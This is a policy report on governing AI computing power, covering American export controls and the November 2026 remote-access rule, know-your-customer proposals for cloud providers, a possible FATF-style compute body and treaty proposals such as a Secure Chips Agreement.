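In September 2024 BIS gave other governments an incentive to match its export controls. It introduced worldwide licence requirements for several new technologies, including quantum computers and some chipmaking tools. An accompanying licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, lets companies ship a listed item without an individual licence to a country that has adopted an equivalent control on it. Japan and the United Kingdom were among the first to qualify. In December, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*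 (2024) extended American controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted equipment exported from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable rules.

The EU then made some of these national measures binding across the bloc. Its 2025 list includes items that Wassenaar had not adopted, numbered in the 500s to distinguish them from Wassenaar entries. These include EUV lithography equipment (3B501.f) and quantum computers (4A506), according to LexBlog's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025). Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry organisation, reports that the Commission argued uniform controls would be more effective and give businesses a level playing field. The British government laid similar changes before Parliament that November.

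Coordination worked quickly because most of the companies that make the critical tools are based in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so three governments could cover most of the market. This kind of coordination would be harder for data centres, which companies can build almost anywhere with enough electricity. The 2023 agreement also has no published text, so outsiders cannot check whether each government has done what it promised.

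### American law in a foreign foundry

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. The largest, TSMC, is in Taiwan and makes most of Nvidia's AI chips. American law may require a licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States.

The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule. BIS treats an item made abroad as subject to American export controls if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American machines, and most chip designers use American software, so the rule covers almost all advanced chips.

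BIS introduced a version for advanced computing chips in October 2022 and widened it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, a licence has been required anywhere in the world if the chip is for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. This report calls both kinds of company "restricted companies".

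Suppose a foundry in Taiwan has made AI chips for a data centre in Malaysia owned by a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. The foundry has to answer several questions before it ships them.

BIS first measures the chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. If this chip performs 700 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is 700 × 8 = 5,600. The main threshold is 4,800, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). A chip with a TPP of 1,600 also counts if its performance is high enough relative to its area, which stops designers from avoiding the rule by using many smaller chips.

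The foundry then checks how it made the chip and who the chip is for. It used an etching machine built with American technology, so the chip is subject to American controls. The Malaysian subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese, so the foundry needs a licence from BIS even though both the factory and the destination are outside the United States and China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in May 2026 guidance that this requirement still applied. BIS has normally refused such applications, though in January 2026 it began reviewing applications to export some chips to China itself case by case.

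With a different owner, the answer would change. These are the results under the rules in force since 19 November 2026:

| Who owns the data centre in Malaysia | Does the foundry need an American licence? |
|---|---|
| A subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| A Malaysian company with no restricted customers | Yes, because BIS now requires one for Malaysia; it reviews applications case by case |
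| An American company with no restricted customers | No, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports |
| An American company that rents large amounts of computing power to restricted companies | Yes |

Foundries must also check the companies that design the chips they make. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can rebut that presumption, for example by showing that BIS has approved the designer. The rule followed the discovery in 2024 that a processor from the Chinese company Huawei contained parts made by TSMC.

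### Strengths and objections

Foreign companies have good reasons to obey, because BIS can fine them or put them on its Entity List, which cuts them off from American goods and technology. A foundry on that list would struggle to repair its machines. After BIS extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, TSMC stopped supplying the company in September 2020. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei in violation of the same rule.

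This method is also far faster than a FATF Recommendation or a treaty. BIS filed its latest rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Companies in Malaysia and Brazil therefore had to respond before their parliaments had discussed it.

Enforcement is slower. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and its agents inspected the company's sites with Singaporean police, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in November 2026. The United States can write rules for companies in Singapore, but its agents need the Singaporean government's cooperation to inspect them.

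Other governments have long objected to American export rules that apply abroad, because states normally regulate conduct on their own territory and by their own citizens and companies. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and Britain and France told companies to honour their contracts. Reagan withdrew the measure that November. European governments have been less confrontational over chips, partly because they share some American concerns about China.

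The Dutch government has preferred to take over licensing decisions from the United States. In September 2024 it extended its own licence requirement to two older types of ASML machine that American rules already covered. ASML then applied to the Dutch government for those licences instead of to BIS.

China calls the rules an abuse of export controls but has copied them. In October 2025 it announced that some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence if those materials made up as little as 0.1% of the product's value. It suspended the measure a month later under a trade truce. If several large countries use such rules, a company could need permission from all of them to ship one machine.

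Allied companies can also be harmed without doing anything wrong. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November 2026 rule, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption.

Another complaint is that American policy changes too often for others to rely on it. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set different limits on chip exports for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It then drafted and withdrew another worldwide licensing rule, as PYMNTS reported in *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026), and formally rescinded the Biden rule in November 2026.

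The administration also approved sales to China that earlier rules would have stopped. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An ally that has given up sales to China at American request may reasonably ask why its companies should keep doing so.

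### The American proposals on cloud customers

A Chinese company that export controls stopped from buying an Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a Malaysian data centre. For years BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. Providers would have to identify foreign customers and the people who owned them, keep the records and certify their programmes to the department. They would also have to report when a foreign customer might be training a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its announcement that other industries already had similar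 requirements, and the proposal was plainly modelled on banking rules. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

The department does not appear to have issued a final version. Public comment closed at the end of April 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders the proposal was based on. A proposed rule is not binding, so American cloud providers have no duty under it.

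The *Remote Access Security Act*, a separate solution proposed in the U.S. Congress, would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS could then require companies to get a licence before letting customers abroad use controlled chips over the internet, and punish those that did not. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The House had also passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate.

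The Senate had still not passed the 2026 bill in mid-November, and it too will lapse unless Congress finishes it before the next one begins in January 2027. Lawmakers were also trying to attach chip provisions to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that one of the drafts would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

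### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS did not wait for Congress and announced an interim final rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Such a rule is binding from its effective date, even while the public can still comment on it. The comment period for this rule runs until 19 January 2027.

The new Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations requires a licence when a company knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. If a data centre in Malaysia rents 700 H100s to a company in Shanghai and has no other restricted customers, it stays below the threshold. If it rents that company 800, a supplier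 that knows this needs a licence to send the chips. Splitting the chips between two sites that share work doesn't avoid the requirement, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

The rule applies to companies that run data centres as well as those that sell them chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. If an operator first serves only Malaysian customers and later rents the same chips to restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer requiring a licence. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products to show an online shopper.

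The rule also includes a limited know-your-customer duty. A supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS expects the data centre to check who owns its customers, and expects the supplier to keep records of those checks. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A data centre that doesn't know its customers therefore risks losing its supply of chips.

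A bank's know-your-customer duties go much further than the data centre's and apply whatever the customer's nationality. The data centre mainly has to find out whether its customers have a parent in an embargoed country, and it has no general duty to report suspicious uses of its chips. The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because a company in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese customer has not exported or transferred them abroad. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company.

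Some Chinese buyers have a similar duty as a condition of an American licence. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires recipients in China to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The duty applies only to companies that receive chips under such a licence.

Current law may not have given BIS the power to issue every part of the November rule, and WilmerHale has raised the same doubt. The 2018 Act covers the export and transfer of items, and BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. But companies may struggle to challenge the rule, since the 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual statute on judicial review.

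BIS also claims that part of the ban has existed since October 2023, when it began requiring a licence for chips shipped to third countries "for" a Chinese company. BIS says this could include chips whose computing power a Chinese company only rents. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as retroactive, because the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting. BIS applies the 2023 requirement when, for instance, a restricted company will use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia has told buyers that it will stop supplying those that rent out more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

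The rule also puts some pressure on governments. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. This resembles a FATF listing, except that one government would decide alone and the target would have had no part in writing the standard.

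No other country appears to require cloud providers to identify customers because they rent AI computing power. Cloud providers do have other legal duties. A 2022 EU directive, for example, requires member states to make cloud and data-centre companies manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Researchers have proposed an international standard or a treaty on compute, but governments have adopted neither.

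### Laws on AI models

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, mainly binds companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them, including companies outside the EU that offer AI systems or models there. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents.

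The AI Act thus uses computing power to decide which developers have extra duties. A company that rents out the chips doesn't have to notify anyone or ask what its customer is training. It has duties under the Act only if it also develops, supplies or uses AI, as Google and Microsoft do.

American state laws take a similar approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish their safety plans, and all must report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

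California nearly regulated compute providers as well. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The law California adopted the following year does not include these requirements.

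The chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for companies that break their promises.

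## Could a FATF-style body put duties on chipmakers and cloud providers?

Governments have no common standard for companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing power. Since 2023, researchers have proposed one modeled on the FATF's. Its rules would be non-binding, but governments would enact them in national law and review each other's results.

### Where the idea came from

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this idea, an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards for the most capable AI systems, help governments adopt them, and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper cites the FATF's reviews of jurisdictions as a precedent. It also says that many states outside the FATF follow its standards because they see this as in their own interest, which understates the pressure on countries that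 legislated to avoid a FATF listing.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not individual firms. The FATF also grades countries, but this proposal adds a trade penalty. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips.

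Neither proposal said much about what a cloud provider would have to do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) described such duties in a plan for the United States. A provider would identify any customer whose computing use approached the amount needed to train a leading model, find out who owned the customer, and ask what the project was for. It would report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. Coming from a country on the FATF's black list could be one warning sign. Egan and Heim suggested that an intergovernmental body like the FATF could later align such rules across countries.

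*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, besides keeping records, cloud providers protect AI models from theft, check some of what customers say about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. It suggests that a FATF-like body could coordinate these duties between countries, and that access to advanced chips could depend on compliance.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes requiring providers to refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified users, as part of a system for pausing AI development. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities itself.

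*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses the technical feasibility of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. It concludes that governments could start with national rules harmonised on the FATF model, because most of the tools for these already exist, and add treaty inspections later. But it also finds the comparison with banking weak in one respect, because financial rules work through banks, whereas companies that train AI on their own chips, as Google and Meta do, don't need a cloud provider.

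### A draft Recommendation and two statutes

Such a company still has to get its chips from somewhere. Even Google, which designs its own, relies on an outside foundry to make them. A standard could therefore place one duty on compute providers and another on companies that make or sell chips. The following draft is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are placeholders:

> Countries should require compute providers to verify the identity of a customer and its beneficial owners before supplying more than 10^25 operations in any 12 months, and to ask which other providers the customer uses. Providers should have to report any customer whose combined use is likely to reach 10^26 operations, and companies that use their own chips on this scale should have to report themselves. Countries should also require chip sellers and foundries to identify anyone who acquires more than 1,000 advanced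 chips in a year, and to report where the chips will go. Authorities should exchange these reports across borders.

The 10^26 figure matches the threshold in California's law on AI developers. As with the FATF's standards, an interpretive note would supply the definitions and the list of required information. Egan and Heim's list for compute providers includes the company's directors and the nationality, home address and date of birth of each beneficial owner.

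These clauses, also illustrative, would put the first sentence into law in two countries:

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | "A compute provider must not supply a customer with more than the specified amount of compute unless it has verified the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners." | "A covered provider shall verify the identity of each customer, foreign or domestic, and its beneficial owners before furnishing compute above the amount set by the Secretary of Commerce." |
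| Why a new statute | The power to make money-laundering regulations concerns financial crime and sanctions | The emergency powers behind the 2024 customer-identification proposal cover foreign customers |
| Who sets the amount | A minister, by regulation | The Commerce Department, by rule |
| Supervisor | Parliament would have to choose one | A new unit in the Commerce Department, as Egan and Heim proposed |

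Both statutes would also need penalties that regulators were willing to use. Egan and Heim point out that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply.

### One training run in two countries

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the maximum speed of an Nvidia H100 at a common level of numerical precision. The number of chips follows from three steps:

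- Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.
- One chip therefore performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.
- Dividing 10^26 by 3.1 × 10^21 gives about 32,000 chips.

If the developer rents all 32,000 from one provider, that provider can see that the run will reach the threshold. If it rents 16,000 from one provider in Virginia and 16,000 from another in Wales, each provider supplies only about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, but here the first warning would come only as the run was finishing.

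Identical laws in the two countries would solve this only if someone added the two providers' amounts together. Under the draft Recommendation, each provider would have to identify the developer before supplying 10^25 operations, which 16,000 chips reach in about 18 days. The developer would have to name its other provider, and both providers would report the combined total. If the developer lied, the American and British authorities could still find the same owner in both providers' customer records, provided they had the power to collect and compare those records. If Britain had no such law, the American authorities would know about only half of the run.

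Banks have faced the same trick, known as structuring, in which customers split cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. Financial intelligence units, the national agencies that receive banks' suspicion reports, exchange information through a network called the Egmont Group, which had 166 members when Egan and Heim wrote. Nothing similar exists for compute. Competing cloud companies that shared customer data with each other might violate antitrust law, so reporting to an authority would be safer.

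Heim and colleagues think splitting is less dangerous than it looks. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers to hide it. This argument holds for a run of 10^27 operations but not for the run in the example, which only just reaches the threshold. Splitting also slows training, because the chips have to exchange results as they work. Still, Ansari reports that developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, but the methods are improving.

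The developer could also rent through two shell companies. Egan and Heim expected the American register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, to make this harder. The United States has since exempted domestic companies from the register, so a provider in Virginia would have to find out for itself who owned the customer.

### Who would have to found it

The FATF began with sixteen members that included the main financial centres. A compute body would need the governments that control the supply of chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also need countries that host large data centres, because developers could otherwise rent computing power there. Egan and Heim estimated that Europe had about a quarter of the world's data centres, though many of those contain few AI chips.

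Taiwan's status is a reason to set up a compute body without a treaty, as the FATF was. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would struggle to join a treaty. The FATF's network is made up of "jurisdictions", which need not be recognised states, and Taiwan belongs to its Asia-Pacific body as Chinese Taipei, alongside China. A compute body could use the same arrangement.

The G7 is the obvious place to start a FATF-style body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* cites the G7's creation of the FATF in 1989 as a model. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, argues that a G7 project can later become global, as the FATF did when it admitted countries such as China. China joined in 2007, eighteen years after the FATF was founded.

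Waiting that long for China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. Some in the industry would prefer to exclude China. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked G7 leaders for an American-led coalition on AI rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the coalition cooperate on the chip trade and exclude China, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). A month later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Nemko Digital's *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026). If each group writes its own standard, a developer could choose which one to follow.

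### What evaluators could check

Evaluators could examine a country's statute and question its supervisor much as FATF assessors do. They could also test more directly than the FATF can with banks whether the system worked, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. For example, a provider with 50,000 advanced chips could supply 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. If its records account for 70 million hours of rentals to identified customers, its supervisor can ask about the other 38 million. The chips may have been idle for those hours, or the provider may have used them itself or rented them to someone it didn't identify. Reports from chip sellers would show whether the provider had 50,000 chips.

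Finding out what a customer did with the chips is harder. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Meters built into the chips could count operations, but no working prototype exists. Ansari estimates that developing and widely installing such mechanisms would take six to eight years or more.

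Evaluators could therefore check customer identities and quantities of compute fairly soon, but not whether a customer followed safety rules during training. That is enough for the draft Recommendation, which covers only identities and quantities.

When a company uses its own data centre, no independent provider can check its figures. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection for such cases. Assessors from other countries would then judge how well a government inspects a few of its most valuable companies, perhaps only one. A published report on so few companies could reveal commercial secrets that a report on hundreds of banks would not.

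### Access to chips instead of a grey list

Certified access to chips is the main candidate to replace the grey list. Governments that control chip exports would let certified countries buy advanced chips without individual licences. A country with a bad evaluation would get a deadline to improve. If it missed the deadline, its companies would need a licence for each large purchase, and in the worst cases exporting governments would refuse those licences.

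The United States already offers this incentive on a small scale through its licence exception for countries that match some of its export controls. Heim and colleagues liken certified access to the use of the American banking system, which they say countries can use freely only if they comply with FATF standards. This comparison overstates the effect of a grey-listing. Withholding chips would be a much more direct penalty, and the affected government could measure its loss by the number of chips not delivered.

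But the threat would be weak against several kinds of country:

- **Countries that already have chips.** Exporters cannot take back chips they have delivered. A country that has just filled its data centres could ignore the threat until it wanted the next generation.
- **Countries with another supplier.** If Chinese chips become good enough, an uncertified country can buy those. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on the United States and its partners keeping their lead, and that it could damage the American chip industry.
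- **The United States.** American companies design most of the chips, and the American government could block its own decertification if the body decided by consensus.

The last group matters most, because a large share of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A compute standard that the United States ignored would miss many of the largest training runs. The FATF has the same problem with American company ownership, but it matters less there because money launderers can use many other countries.

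Other governments would also have to trust that good behaviour would earn them chips, which is difficult after the quick reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule. A future president could refuse chips to a certified country during a trade dispute, or approve them for an uncertified one in return for investment. American officials would have to accept the body's verdict even when it was inconvenient, and they have had little reason to give up their discretion over who gets chips.

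The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would not depend on control of chips, and it could also put pressure on the United States. But it would be very hard to apply, because customs officers can't tell whether a manufacturer used AI to design a car, and AI may soon play some part in making most goods. Shankar suggests restricting access to advanced AI systems or cloud services instead. Providers can stop a service at any time, but Shankar warns that the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

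### Which companies would lobby for it

A data-centre operator in Malaysia could have the same reason to lobby as a bank in a listed country. The operator may have borrowed money for buildings and a power connection, and without chips it has nothing to rent out. If Malaysia lost its certification because it had no customer-identification law, the operator and its lenders would have a strong reason to ask parliament for one.

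Large cloud companies might support the standard for other reasons. Microsoft called for know-your-customer rules for advanced AI in 2023, and Egan and Heim thought this could help persuade governments such as Britain's. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a study of international institutions, includes the FATF among bodies that help countries apply standards consistently. A company that already has a large compliance department can meet new duties more easily than a small competitor, so some of this support may be self-interested. Common rules would also spare a company with data centres in twenty countries from following twenty different procedures.

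Chipmakers' support would probably depend on the details. Certification could give Nvidia quicker and more predictable access to many markets, but it would lose or have to delay sales to uncertified countries. Companies that train models in their own data centres would gain little, because they have no cloud customers to reassure, and they would have to report on themselves.

In some countries the government is itself a customer. Heim and colleagues note that India, Japan and the United Kingdom have looked for ways to build their own national computing capacity, which could reduce their interest in common rules. A ministry that owns a supercomputer is unlikely to push for more supervision of its own facilities.

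### Few companies and rival powers

One reason for an international body is that a customer can rent chips in another country within days. Heim and colleagues also fear that some governments would offer weak rules to attract data centres, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. Such a body may still be unnecessary, because the industry has few large companies and three governments coordinated controls on chipmaking tools without one. The small number of companies also makes supervision cheaper. In 2022 banks and other financial institutions spent an estimated 274 billion dollars worldwide on compliance with financial-crime rules, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would initially have covered only a handful of customers.

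Rivalry between the United States and China is a more serious obstacle. Nearly every government wants to stop terrorists from raising money, even if they disagree about who the terrorists are. But advanced AI may bring military and economic power, so a government could gain by letting its own developers train in secret. Each side also has reason to fear spying. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and American authorities can order cloud companies to hand over foreigners' data. Neither government would readily tell the other which companies were training large models.

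A narrower exchange of information might be acceptable. Each country could keep its reports at home and use a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two parties find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. The authorities would learn only which customers were renting in both countries. This would not reveal a training run that a government had decided to hide, so it would work better against evasion by private actors than by states.

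Even allies would need safeguards to share customer information. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the US. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider with a customer in an allied country could report to that country's government, which would share some information with the US government.

### Eleven years to the first list

Ansari estimates that a few countries will control advanced chip manufacturing until sometime between 2032 and 2036. If governments founded a compute body in 2027 and it took eleven years to publish its first list, as the FATF did, the list would appear in 2038, when withholding chips might no longer work.

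A new body could move faster than the FATF did because it could copy procedures that the FATF had to invent, and it could start with the few dozen countries that have large AI data centres. But the FATF's experience with crypto suggests a limit to how much faster. The FATF already had members, staff and a list that countries feared being put on, yet almost five years after it began its crypto standard, most of the jurisdictions it surveyed still had no travel rule. At that speed, a compute standard begun in 2027 would have reached only a minority of countries by about 2032.

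### A threshold that ages

Technical progress could make the standard obsolete even if governments adopted it quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with far fewer chips:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days |
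|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 10^24 | 320 |

Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but hundreds or thousands of ordinary customers would then cross it, and the scheme would no longer be cheap. The largest developers also use more computing power every year, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to monitor only them. Governments would have to choose between monitoring the most advanced developers and monitoring anyone who could build a model with a particular dangerous ability, because a single threshold is unlikely to do both for long.

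Milton Mueller, whom Ansari treats as the most sceptical critic, objects to the whole approach. He argues that AI is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computing in general. His argument is persuasive against any plan to stop small models from spreading. It is weaker against a duty to identify someone who rents 16,000 expensive chips, because a provider would hardly rent out that many without knowing who will pay.

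Thresholds for training also leave out most computing. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), most computing power goes into running finished models, and developers can improve a model's answers by using more computing time for each question. Ansari found almost no proposals for governing the computing used to run models, though *Beyond Training* (2026) has since classified possible measures. The draft Recommendation counts all operations, whatever their purpose, which avoids this problem. But companies with popular chatbots would cross the threshold along with the developers of new models, and the authorities would have to sort through more reports.

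A compute body could keep its threshold in an interpretive note and review it every year, much as Egan and Heim recommend. National laws would have to let a minister or regulator change the threshold just as quickly. If the body decided by consensus, a member whose companies would be newly affected could still block the change.

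## Could a treaty put duties on chipmakers and cloud providers?

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, but it would put almost no duties on companies for making chips or renting them out. Researchers have proposed treaties that would require much more. One would use access to chips to make countries regulate AI, and another would stop the training of larger models.

### The Council of Europe's convention

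In May 2024, ministers of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Countries outside Europe may also join. The first signatories that September included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, as Irish Tech News reported. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

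Article 3 applies the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private actors' AI activities, but may choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it can later change. Letting parties choose was a compromise, since the United States and some other governments did not want to promise to regulate companies.

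In its declaration, Ukraine chose other measures. The EU chose to use its AI Act to apply the treaty's obligations to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. That Act puts no duties on companies that only rent out chips, so even the stricter option does not bind them.

The treaty's obligations concern AI systems and the people they affect. If a cloud provider sold software that screens job applicants, a party that chose the stricter option would have to ensure that rejected applicants could find out about the software and challenge its decisions. The treaty sets no specific duty for a provider that only rents chips to the software's maker, or for Nvidia. Article 3 also exempts national security and most research on systems not yet available for use, so a large training run would mostly fall outside the treaty.

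The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified in May 2026 but is not a member of the Council. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed no other ratification by mid-October.

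### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international inspection agency and a treaty on chips, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Article III of the NPT lets parties supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check how those countries use it. Parties to the Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country until the new agency had found that the country met its standards.

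Belfield describes the agreement without drafting its articles. In outline, it would work like this:

| Duty on the state | Law the state would need | Duty on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold advanced chips from uncertified countries | An export-control rule barring licences for those countries | Chip companies may not fill large orders from them |
| Track advanced chips from factory to destruction | A statute or regulation creating a registry | Makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer |
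| Meet the agency's standards for AI development | A statute on developers of the largest models and on data centres | Developers give notice of large training runs and share safety tests; data centres report usage and admit auditors |

The United States could probably do the first of these by regulation, since BIS already decides which chip exports need a licence. The third would need an act of Congress. Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would later make random checks, and if a chip had gone missing, its last registered holder would be held accountable.

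If Malaysia stayed out of the treaty, its data centres could keep their existing chips but could not buy large numbers of new ones until the country passed the necessary laws and the agency certified it. Belfield expects this to hurt quickly, because AI chips go out of date within a few years. The parties would also have a commercial reason to enforce the ban, since a "compute haven" with no rules would undercut their own companies.

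Belfield's later phases deal with chips that a country has already received. One method would check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals take time to travel, so too slow a reply would mean the chip was too far away. Another method would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed approval from abroad. That would give exporters some control over chips they had already delivered, but few governments would want their data centres full of chips that a foreign government could switch off.

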